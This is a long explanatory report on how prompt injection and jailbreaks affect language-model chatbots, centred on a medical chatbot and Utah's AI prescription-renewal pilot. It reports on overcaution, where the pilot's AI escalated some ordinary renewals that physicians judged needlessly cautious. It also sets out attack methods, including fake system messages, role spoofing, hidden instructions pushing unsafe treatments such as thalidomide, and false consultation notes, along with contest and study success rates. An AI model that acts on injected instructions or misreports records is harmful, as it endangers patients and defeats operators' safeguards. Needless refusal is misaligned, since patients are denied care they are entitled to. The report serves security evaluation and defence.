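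The paper extends the result to some common defences. A protective system prompt increases the length of the prompt guaranteed to defeat it, but only roughly in proportion to its own length. In the Llama 2 test, a default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Conversation also favours the defender somewhat, because each refusal becomes part of the text and makes further refusals more likely. An operator might also generate many replies and show only the best. Choosing the best of 100 adds log(100)/β sentences to the guaranteed length, or about four at the tripling rate.

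These lengths are all upper limits, so a shorter prompt may work, but the theorem does not guarantee that an attacker will find one. Ordinary users have no access to P₋, although the Llama 2 test suggests that a skilled attacker could build a usable substitute. The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, so it does not guarantee a long, coherent harmful answer.

Distinguishability is the assumption most open to doubt for newer models, because developers now train them on large numbers of attacks. If hostile user messages followed by refusals are also likely under the well-behaved source, then a hostile message is no longer good evidence for the bad source, and adding more may achieve nothing. Whether training has had this effect cannot be determined from the theorem and has to be tested by experiment.

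The theorem's larger omission is everything outside the model. It assumes that the attacker's prompt reaches the model and that the reply counts as a failure as soon as the model writes it. But an input filter or a limit on message length could block the prompt, and an output filter could withhold the reply. The theorem applies even less to a fixed check on the dose, which works the same way whatever the model writes. If its assumptions hold, the theorem therefore supports the claim that any model can be jailbroken, but not the claim that any product can be made to do anything.

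### Training models to rank instructions

Developers mainly address the mixing of instructions and data with the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI's researchers introduced in 2024. They train the model to rank instructions by source and to follow the higher-ranking one when two conflict. OpenAI's current ranking, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool. "System" here means OpenAI's own rules, "developer" means the company that builds the product (the operator, in Doctronic's case), and "tool" means material that software has fetched, such as a web page or a record.

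Guo and colleagues define the rule as a procedure that starts with all possible replies and goes down the ranking. At each level, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy that level's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores the conflicting instructions. For example, if Doctronic's system prompt allows renewals only at the existing dose, the procedure removes every reply that grants 40 mg. The model should still comply if the patient asks for an answer in Spanish, because some of the remaining replies are in Spanish. It should ignore a request for 40 mg, because no remaining reply grants it.

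A model learns to approximate this procedure from examples rather than executing it as a program would, and researchers have tried several ways of teaching it. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes rewriting half of a set of user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and rewarding the model for working out which instruction ranks higher. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept revising its attacks as GPT-5-Mini improved. This raised GPT-5-Mini's average resistance across 16 sets of tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. It also improved resistance to fake system messages, a type of attack similar to Mindgard's.

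They then paid 127 people with no special access to attack the models, with a cash bounty for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2 percent of their assigned tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the retrained one, although they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (52 on average, up from 33). The retrained model also did slightly worse on two measures of how much users like its answers.

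OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with its flagship model in September, reports much higher resistance, 99.99 percent, to users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI ran these tests itself with an automated attacker and used the same general approach to train the model. The result is good evidence that the model withstands attacks of that kind, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a patient human attacker with a new idea. There are more measurements of how current models fare against such attackers.

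Differences between models matter at least as much as progress at the frontier. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. Models followed the higher-ranking instruction in 32.9 to 97.8 percent of cases, depending on the configuration. The average was 84.6 percent when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6 percent when the conflicting instruction was inside material from a tool. Most of the tests were simple conflicts in a single message, so the failures did not require a skilled attacker.

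The most worrying result for a medical product was that models resisted only 45.4 percent of the time, on average, when text inside a fetched document told them to misreport the document's contents. They resisted instructions to close other people's support tickets 94.0 percent of the time. A model may therefore refuse an obviously unauthorised action but still misreport a record.

The system prompt's wording also affected compliance. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule, average compliance with the prompt was 78.3 percent when it simply stated the rule, and 93.2 percent when it added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. An operator can add such clauses quickly, but for one weaker model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, they raised compliance from 33.1 percent to only 70.6 percent. Doctronic has not publicly said which model its chatbot uses, so outsiders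 cannot tell where it falls in this range.

Some of the remaining failures occur because the model gives the wrong instruction too much weight. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally overweight a user's request relative to the system's rule. In other cases, ranking the system above the user helps the attacker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) examines attacks in which text passes as coming from a more privileged source. A model that has learned to obey the system above all else will then obey the attacker's text. Learning the ranking more thoroughly does not help unless the model also gets better at recognising where text comes from.

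Real products also have more sources of text than the hierarchy has levels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, gave models tasks with up to 12 explicitly ranked levels of instruction and no attempt at deception. The best models completed fewer than half of the tasks correctly. One mistake failed the whole task, so the models may still have resolved most individual conflicts correctly, but the result suggests that they do not handle fine distinctions of rank reliably.

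Doctronic's chatbot needs to distinguish the operator's rules from a patient's consultation note. If the product adds the note to the end of the system prompt, the note gets the same rank as the rules above it, and even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly has no basis for treating it as less trustworthy. The operator would have to put the note in a lower-ranked part of the input or clearly mark it as unverified.

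Even a perfect ranking of instructions would help only when instructions conflict, and many deceptions do not create a conflict. An operator might tell the model to follow current medical guidance, and a user could supply invented guidance without contradicting that instruction. If the model believes the invented guidance, it will give dangerous advice by following the operator's instruction. The lisinopril patient could get dangerous advice in the same way by giving a false answer about her symptoms.

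## How often do prompt-based attacks succeed against current models?

A single attempt to jailbreak a leading model usually fails, but an attacker who can keep trying usually succeeds. Published success rates range from under 1 percent to 100 percent, partly because some models resist attacks much better than others and researchers count successes differently.

### Attempts, sessions and behaviours

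A single competition can produce very different success rates. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to attack 22 models from eight developers. Nearly 2,000 people competed for prizes totalling $171,800. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 44 invented scenarios, the models acted as agents, meaning they could use simulated software tools as well as talk. In one attack, a participant got an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records.

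*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. The success rate was 12.7 percent when counted by session. Every model was made to break every rule at least once, so the success rate by behaviour was 100 percent.

The 3.4 percent figure is the best guide to whether a single attempt will succeed, but the 100 percent figure matters more to an operator who wants to rely on a model to follow a rule. One successful attack may be enough to cause harm, and other people can copy it.

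Repetition explains much of the gap. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then one try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, five tries succeed about 5 percent of the time and 100 tries about 63 percent of the time.

A follow-up contest gives rates for somewhat newer models. It covered only indirect prompt injection, and an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with 8,648 successes, as reported by He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula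 turns such rates into the following chances:

| Success rate per try | Within 5 tries | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (lowest in the follow-up contest) | 2% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 3.4% (average in the 2025 contest) | 16% | 29% | 97% |
| 8.5% (highest in the follow-up contest) | 36% | 59% | over 99% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than it predicts. But an average of 1 percent might also mean that one person in 100 has a method that always works and the other 99 have methods that never do. Trying again would not help those 99 unless the one person shared the method.

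In the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. The organisers picked 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One query was enough to make a model break the rules on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, most models failed on nearly all of them. Someone attacking a small company's chatbot could therefore start with methods that other people had already developed against better-defended models.

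Developers' own figures are not much more reassuring. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, collected the rates that developers had reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Prompt injection succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries, and the rate declined slightly over time. If the tries were independent, that would imply a success rate of nearly 7 percent per try.

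Reported success rates also depend on how researchers judge success. Gray Swan had 1.8 million attempts to mark, so it used AI judges first and left disputed cases to human experts. AI judges make mistakes, and an attack can fool the judge instead of the target model. Some researchers count any breach of a rule as a success, while others require detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

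### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Many developers of defences test them on a fixed list of known attack prompts. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they only measure resistance to known attacks, and a real attacker can change a prompt when it fails.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. In most of the attacks, a program proposed prompts, scored how well each one worked, and used the scores to produce better ones. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

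Most of the 12 defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Against the adaptive attacks, the rate was above 90 percent for most of them:

- Two defences used extra wording to keep the model focused on its proper task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95 percent of the time.
- One defence trained the model on examples of prompt injection. The success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent.
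- Four defences were separate filters that looked for attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them, including a commercial product from Google, and 71 percent of the time against the fourth.
- One defence ran the model a second time with a different request and compared the results. The attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95 percent with it.

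On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

These figures are for a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit computing power, and when they attacked the filters, their program could see each filter's confidence score. A patient typing into a medical chatbot cannot see that score. They were testing whether the defences were reliable, not how much effort an average attacker would need. They also accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

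Still, their human attackers succeeded even though they often had only limited feedback. So when a company reports that its chatbot blocked 99 percent of attacks, the figure is little evidence that the chatbot is secure unless the attackers knew about the defence and had time to work on it. Doctronic's "ongoing adversarial testing" may or may not meet those conditions.

### How long it takes an expert

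Another way to measure resistance is to time how long a skilled attacker takes to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute does this for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a range of harmful requests to the same model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the effort needed had risen sharply for some systems. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method.

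This is real progress, since seven hours of expert work would put off most people, and the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer. But it applies only to some systems, and other recent models still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. Using data from the Gray Swan contest, the Institute also found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning the score accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

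The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar overall judgment in February 2026. Developers had made their models harder to attack, but attackers "still succeed at a high rate", and progress against the worst-case attacks had been slow.

### Models of late 2026

Results for the newest models depend heavily on the test. OpenAI measured 99.99 percent resistance for GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker. If that rate held for every attack, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have only about a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But human participants in Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded where automated search had failed.

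*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested AI coding agents that controlled robot arms and found a very different result for the same model, GPT-6 Astra. The model reached an unsafe state in 72 percent of episodes when set to reason briefly and 94 percent when set to reason at length. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 82 to 91 percent of cases across the five settings tested, which included two other recent OpenAI models. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation.

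The percentages appear to be fractions of about 35 episodes per setting, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Controlling a robot arm is also very different from giving medical advice, and some episodes involved a plainly harmful request rather than an attempt to override a rule. Even so, GPT-6 Astra may not reach 99.99 percent in every product that uses it. A model can be very good at ranking conflicting instructions in a chat and still act on harmful text it encounters elsewhere.

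Developers evidently don't regard the problem as solved. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran its indirect prompt injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, in partnership with British and American government institutes and the major developers. Several developers were also sponsoring a larger bounty programme for attacks on agents in commercial use.

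### Filters that make attacks expensive

The best public evidence that a defence can work comes from Anthropic, which developed input and output filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block. Anthropic uses a model to write a large number of examples of each kind, rewrites many of them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the filters on the results. The output filter runs as the model writes and can stop a reply partway through.

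Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype that guarded information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to find one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody succeeded, although some participants extracted some harmful information. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

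A revised version was more usable. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86 percent succeeded against the model alone and 4.4 percent with the filters added. The filters increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered model for a week in February 2025. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions together spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

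Anthropic points out that the demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, and the company did not update the filters during the week. An attacker seeking a weapon would have no such grader, and an operator could investigate a user who kept setting off the filters.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which uses less computation and is apparently stronger. The older filters examined the prompt and the reply separately, so attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. The new system evaluates each reply in the context of its prompt. It saves computation by first running a lightweight check on the model's internal activity and sending only the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent,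 to a separate AI filter.

Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against this system. They found no universal jailbreak and only one attack that Anthropic classed as high-risk, meaning it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests. It added only 3.5 percent as much computation as the earlier generation's filters had.

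The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The researchers' tests of the earlier generation found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. Another group of attackers might also succeed where the first failed. An intermediate version seemed to have no universal jailbreak until experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

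People with some stake in the results ran all of these tests except the robot experiment, and Anthropic's researchers were testing their own product. But they published the successful attacks as well as the failed ones, and the Institute's finding that some jailbreaks now take hours instead of minutes fits their account.

### Why the protection does not extend to medical advice

Anthropic's filters work well partly because almost no ordinary user needs detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so a filter can block nearly everything close to the subject and inconvenience very few people. Blocking medical advice that broadly would inconvenience many ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues' sample constitution rightly includes "listing common medications" among its harmless categories.

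A medical chatbot can't block discussion of doses, and the words alone often don't show whether a dose is dangerous, as with the request for 40 mg of lisinopril.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) said its testers took five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. In some cases, they got answers to malicious requests without a jailbreak. Mindgard's methamphetamine result would probably have fallen outside Anthropic's filters too, because the constitution used in tests of those filters covered weapons, not illegal drugs.

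The tests of the filters also require much more of the attacker than a medical attack would. Someone trying to build a weapon needs many detailed and correct answers, so Anthropic's researchers count only methods that work on most of a list of questions. An attack that worked on one question out of eight would count as a near-total failure in the weapons test, but it might be enough to corrupt a consultation note, because a false dose is a single number.

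Attacks that seek weapons information can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two methods of disguising requests and replies, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one method and 49 percent with the other. A person who wants a chatbot to endorse the wrong dose of a common drug doesn't need such disguises, because the request doesn't look forbidden.

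### Medical models under attack

Two recent studies looked directly at medical advice. The first, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025), used 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient consulted a chatbot. The researchers added hidden instructions to one of the patient's messages to push the chatbot towards a particular treatment, either by tailoring the suggestion to the patient's situation or by citing invented research and guidelines. The treatments ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to oxycodone for a tension headache.

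The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three small, inexpensive models, with and without the attack, which gave 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the attacked conversations (94.4 percent), compared with four of the controls. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it in all 36 of their conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36.

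After the simulated patient asked directly about safety, the models still gave the manipulated recommendation in 75 of the 108 conversations. At the same stage, the chatbot gave mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of the 36 opioid control conversations, which involved no attack.

These three models were already old when the study appeared, so Lee and colleagues ran a small follow-up on the leading models of autumn 2025. In the one scenario they tested, a pregnant patient asks for help with nausea and the attack promotes thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five attacked conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of them recommended it without the attack.

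With only five runs per model, the exact rates are uncertain. A model that failed 55 percent of the time would still fail all five runs in one experiment out of 20. Newer models have also since replaced these three. But thalidomide in pregnancy is among the best-known dangers in medicine, so if refusal training protected patients against any bad prescription, it should have protected them against this one.

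The study simulated a third party tampering with a patient's message before it reached the chatbot, for example through malicious code in the patient's browser. The victim would be a patient who had done nothing unusual. Mindgard's researchers typed their attack themselves, but in both cases the model receives the false material as part of the user's message, so the study's results are relevant to both kinds of attack. However, the study tested models through a programming interface, and a finished product might have additional filters.

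The second study, published in Lancet Digital Health, ran a simpler test of whether models accept false medical statements. According to N1, the 20 models accepted nearly half of the false claims in realistic hospital notes. Omar and colleagues sent the models 3.4 million prompts, using real hospital discharge notes with false claims inserted, health myths from social media, and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises the findings as showing that existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language.

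These prompts did not adapt to each model's defences, so a deliberate attacker could probably succeed more often. The study appeared in 2026, so its models predate the newest ones, and its average over 20 models hides differences between them. But it measures a kind of failure that jailbreak tests can miss. A developer could make a model much more resistant to jailbreaks without making it any less likely to accept a false discharge note.

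### What an operator should expect

A motivated person can probably get dangerous medical text out of a typical company's chatbot in an afternoon, and possibly in minutes, so Mindgard's success on its first day of testing is unsurprising. Choosing a model carefully could make the attack considerably harder, since the best and worst models in Gray Swan's follow-up contest differed seventeenfold, but no model in either contest resisted every attack.

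Most users never try to attack a chatbot, so these figures don't measure the chance that an ordinary patient receives bad advice. The number of failures an operator can expect also depends on the total number of attacks. A chatbot that resisted 99.9 percent of attacks and received 5,000 in a year would still fail about five times.

Limiting retries would help if the operator could recognise a failed attack. At a 1 percent success rate, an attacker whose account is closed after five tries has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding with each account. This is a practical defence against people asking about nerve agents, because their failed attempts are easy to spot. It is much less useful against someone who keeps giving a medical chatbot slightly different false histories, because each attempt may look like an ordinary consultation.

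The best-defended systems are harder to jailbreak, but only on the subjects their developers chose to protect. Finding a universal jailbreak for those subjects can take an expert many hours, and the operator may notice the attempts before one succeeds. A medical company that built its chatbot on such a system would inherit strong protection against questions about weapons, but the published results give no reason to expect comparable protection against a false claim about a patient's blood-pressure medicine.

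## How does the system in Utah's pilot differ from the public chatbot?

Doctronic's main defence is that its pilot system does not rely on a chatbot to resist attacks. A patient must prove her identity and show that she already has a prescription, and in the first phase a physician must approve the renewal before it reaches a pharmacy.

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division contains the fullest public account of these safeguards. Most of the detail comes from Schedule B, a proposal that Doctronic wrote and must follow under the agreement. The state can therefore hold the company to these promises, but they do not show how well the system works.

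The two deployments are clearly separate in law, because the agreement covers prescription renewals and excludes every other service on Doctronic's website, leaving the public chatbot under ordinary law. Their technical separation is much less clear. Pavelle claims that the Utah system has a different structure, but Schedule B describes renewals as a new use of the company's existing "health assistant". It mentions a "multi-agent AI system" but does not name the models or require Doctronic to run them separately from the public chatbot. Doctronic may well have built a separate version anyway.

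### From request to pharmacy

Suppose the lisinopril patient wants to renew her usual 10 mg. She creates a free account and asks for a renewal. Doctronic must then tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data, and how she can complain to the state, and she must acknowledge this before continuing. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a January 2026 Politico report, patients also verify that they are physically in Utah. The agreement limits renewals to Utah residents but contains no procedure for checking location.

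An outside company then verifies her identity to a federal standard, IAL2, which requires evidence that the claimed identity is real and belongs to the applicant. Doctronic says the check is meant to stop people from collecting extra refills through several accounts. The company describes its public chatbot as "private, anonymous, and free" by default. An attacker can easily return to the public chatbot as a new user, but repeated attempts in the pilot would all trace back to one verified person.

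Next, she photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The AI reads the drug and dose from the picture and matches the name to her verified identity. If it can't, it declines the request and gives her an address for technical support. If it can, Doctronic queries Surescripts, a national network that carries prescriptions and medication histories. When Surescripts has a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah.

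So the 10 mg should come from the bottle and the pharmacy records, not from anything the patient types. But the agreement does not specify what happens if Surescripts has no record of the prescription, or if the photograph shows a newer prescription than Surescripts does. A newer prescription in the photograph could be a real change that has not reached Surescripts, or the picture could have been edited. A general rule sends cases with conflicting information to a physician, and it would presumably apply here.

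The health assistant then takes a medical history. It has to confirm how the patient takes the drug and for what condition, and ask whether the drug is working and whether she has side effects or other symptoms. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due, and checks her other medicines and supplements for dangerous interactions. That check depends on an accurate list, and a supplement bought without a prescription would normally be on it only if she mentioned it.

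The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) acknowledges that the Surescripts record is a list of filled prescriptions, not a medical history. The record does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, or diagnoses that a patient does not mention, such as kidney disease or a recent pregnancy. Each of these could matter for lisinopril, which the kidneys clear from the body.

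The office argued in the same memorandum that many ordinary renewals happen with no more information than this. For example, Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine based on their own records. But the office conceded that the comparison was incomplete, because a pharmacist or emergency doctor also meets the patient. It also conceded that missing information generally matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

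Under the proposed compromise, Doctronic would urge patients on their first or second visit to share their health records or accept a free telehealth appointment, but could still renew prescriptions for those who declined both. The office rejected a strict requirement partly because it would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1 percent of Utah adults by one estimate.

The AI then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether a renewal is appropriate. It can approve a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days at the existing dose. It may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan, so a request for 40 mg should go to a physician. Cases also go to a physician if they fall outside the guidelines, look medically complex or raise a safety concern, or if the patient asks for a human.

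An approved renewal goes to the patient's chosen pharmacy. In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews it before it is sent. Doctronic must identify the order as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it back to one of the company's physicians. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every order has a physician's name on it, even in later phases when no physician reviews it first. The agreement limits how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician, but does not state the limit.

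### The two deployments compared

The table gives the source of each claim. A "contract term" is a promise in the agreement, a "state finding" is a conclusion that Utah's AI office has published, and a "company claim" is a statement by Doctronic about its own product. Some of what outsiders know about the public chatbot comes only from Mindgard's tests.

| | Public chatbot | Pilot system |
|---|---|---|
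| Who may use it | Anyone, anonymously by default (company claim) | Utah residents with an account and a verified identity (contract term) |
| Where the drug and dose come from | What the user types, plus stored consultation notes (Mindgard's finding) | A photograph of the bottle or label, then Surescripts (contract term) |
| What the model may cause to happen | Advice to the user, and a note that goes to a physician before a video visit (Mindgard's finding) | A 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal of an existing prescription (contract term) |
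| Which medicines are excluded | Controlled substances, for prescribing (company claim); the chatbot still discussed them (Mindgard's finding) | Everything outside the formulary, including controlled substances (contract term); "hard stops" prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances (state finding) |
| Who reviews the result | A licensed physician, for every prescription (company claim) | A physician beforehand, then afterwards, then for a sample only (contract term) |
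| What the company logs | Consultation notes, which the product reuses in later chats (Mindgard's finding) | Every decision point, with monthly reports to the state (contract term) |

The "hard stops" are probably fixed checks, though the office has not explained how they work. The agreement forbids the AI from renewing anything outside the formulary, but does not specify whether ordinary software enforces this or a model only has the list in its instructions. It also does not specify what compares the dose in the final order with the dose on record. Pavelle argues that a chatbot can promise a prescription without issuing one, which implies that ordinary software makes these comparisons, but Doctronic does not appear to have published the design.

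Several of the other safeguards in Schedule B also use AI. One language model acts as a judge and reviews every patient interaction. A monitoring system checks in real time for replies that depart from medical guidelines or from renewing prescriptions, and another component flags dangerous interactions and signs that a patient is getting worse. These safeguards may catch many accidental errors, but the agreement does not require Doctronic to test any of them against prompt-based attacks.

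The formulary is the clearest limit on what the pilot system can do. The signed version has 192 entries, including lisinopril but no opioid painkillers, so the system is not authorized to renew the OxyContin in Mindgard's test. Becker's reported that the pilot excludes "pain management drugs", but that description is too broad because the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several muscle relaxants.

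The office has also had to correct the list, removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. In its May memorandum, the office said the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposed requiring a recent blood test for renewals of chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and current laboratory results on file for three drugs that prevent blood clots.

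### The three phases

The agreement reduces physician review in three steps:

- In Phase 1, which covers the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every AI-generated renewal decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- In Phase 2, which covers the next 1,000 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- In Phase 3, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of all processed renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and reviews the system's performance and clinical outcomes every year.

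The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across the whole pilot, whereas Becker's gave the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. They can both be right, because the state later changed the rule. According to the office's FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the office has approved the move. The FAQ does not date the change, but the parties may have agreed on it around the launch, since Politico was already reporting a count by class on January 6.

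The new rule is more cautious. The formulary sorts its medicines into nine classes, and if those are the "groups", the whole list would need at least 2,250 prescriptions to leave Phase 1. The class of drugs that prevent clotting has only five entries, and under the new rule, successful blood-pressure renewals could not exempt them from prior review. It is unclear from the FAQ whether Phase 2 still covers 1,000 patients or how the state would now count them.

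Doctronic is supposed to perform well against its benchmarks as well as reach 250. In Phase 1, the benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The signed agreement sets no pass mark for any of them. Utah has been stricter with its newer "care pathway" pilots, in which AI may diagnose and treat a few conditions such as mild acne. Those pilots need at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and physicians, and no missed hard stops, before review can happen after the fact.

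### Results from the first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed in 91 percent of those. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who judged 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

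Together, these figures mean that the AI and the first physician agreed in about 85 percent of all cases. In most of the disagreements, the AI was more cautious than the physician. The state welcomed this and said it was not rushing to reduce the overcaution. Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the five-month results would then no longer describe the system in use.

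Neither article gives the number of cases behind the percentages, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, 91 percent agreement would be compatible with a true rate from about 84 to 95 percent. With 1,000 renewals, the range would be about 89 to 93 percent. The state probably has the totals, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report each month how many requests its AI accepted and denied.

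Fierce Healthcare also reported that in 97 percent of the recommended renewals, either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. This figure deserves less weight than the 91 percent because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had asked for more information. That review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second review of the renewals the first physician had approved might also have found some mistakes.

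If Utah applied the 95 percent standard from its care pathway pilots to Doctronic, the system would fail on the figure based on the first physician's judgment but pass on the combined figure. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, describes clinicians as agreeing with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be a fairer comparison than either figure, but the slides give no numbers for it.

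Physicians who work for Doctronic made all of these judgments, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. They judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. A patient who concealed a pregnancy or submitted an altered photograph could deceive both the AI and the physician, and the case would count as agreement. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the system handles honest patients much as Doctronic's physicians would, but almost no evidence of how it handles dishonest ones.

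About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic analyzed the cases where its AI and physicians disagreed and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. This is mildly reassuring, but even 250 renewals without a serious incident would be compatible with a true incident rate of roughly 1 in 80. Physicians had also approved all of those renewals, so we cannot tell from the record what would have happened without their review.

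### The state's response to red teaming

In the same update, the office disclosed that a "third-party red teaming report" had found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". It did not name the testers, describe the vulnerabilities, or make clear whether the testers had attacked the pilot system or the public chatbot. The timing fits Mindgard's report on the public chatbot, but the office may have meant another, unpublished test.

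The office responded with the assurance about guardrails, which was limited to "typical users", and mentioned hard stops for controlled substances. The hard stops also apply to attackers, but only for medicines that the pilot was never allowed to renew. Neither statement addresses someone who uses false answers or an altered photograph to obtain a medicine on the formulary. The office said it might require changes if the risks warranted them. Its FAQ later listed the contract changes as the new counting rule and the removal of the two drugs, and neither defends against prompt-based attacks.

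### The medical board's call for suspension

The strongest opposition to the pilot came from the state's own medical board, which was concerned about clinical judgment, not security. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter dated April 20, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that the state suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion.

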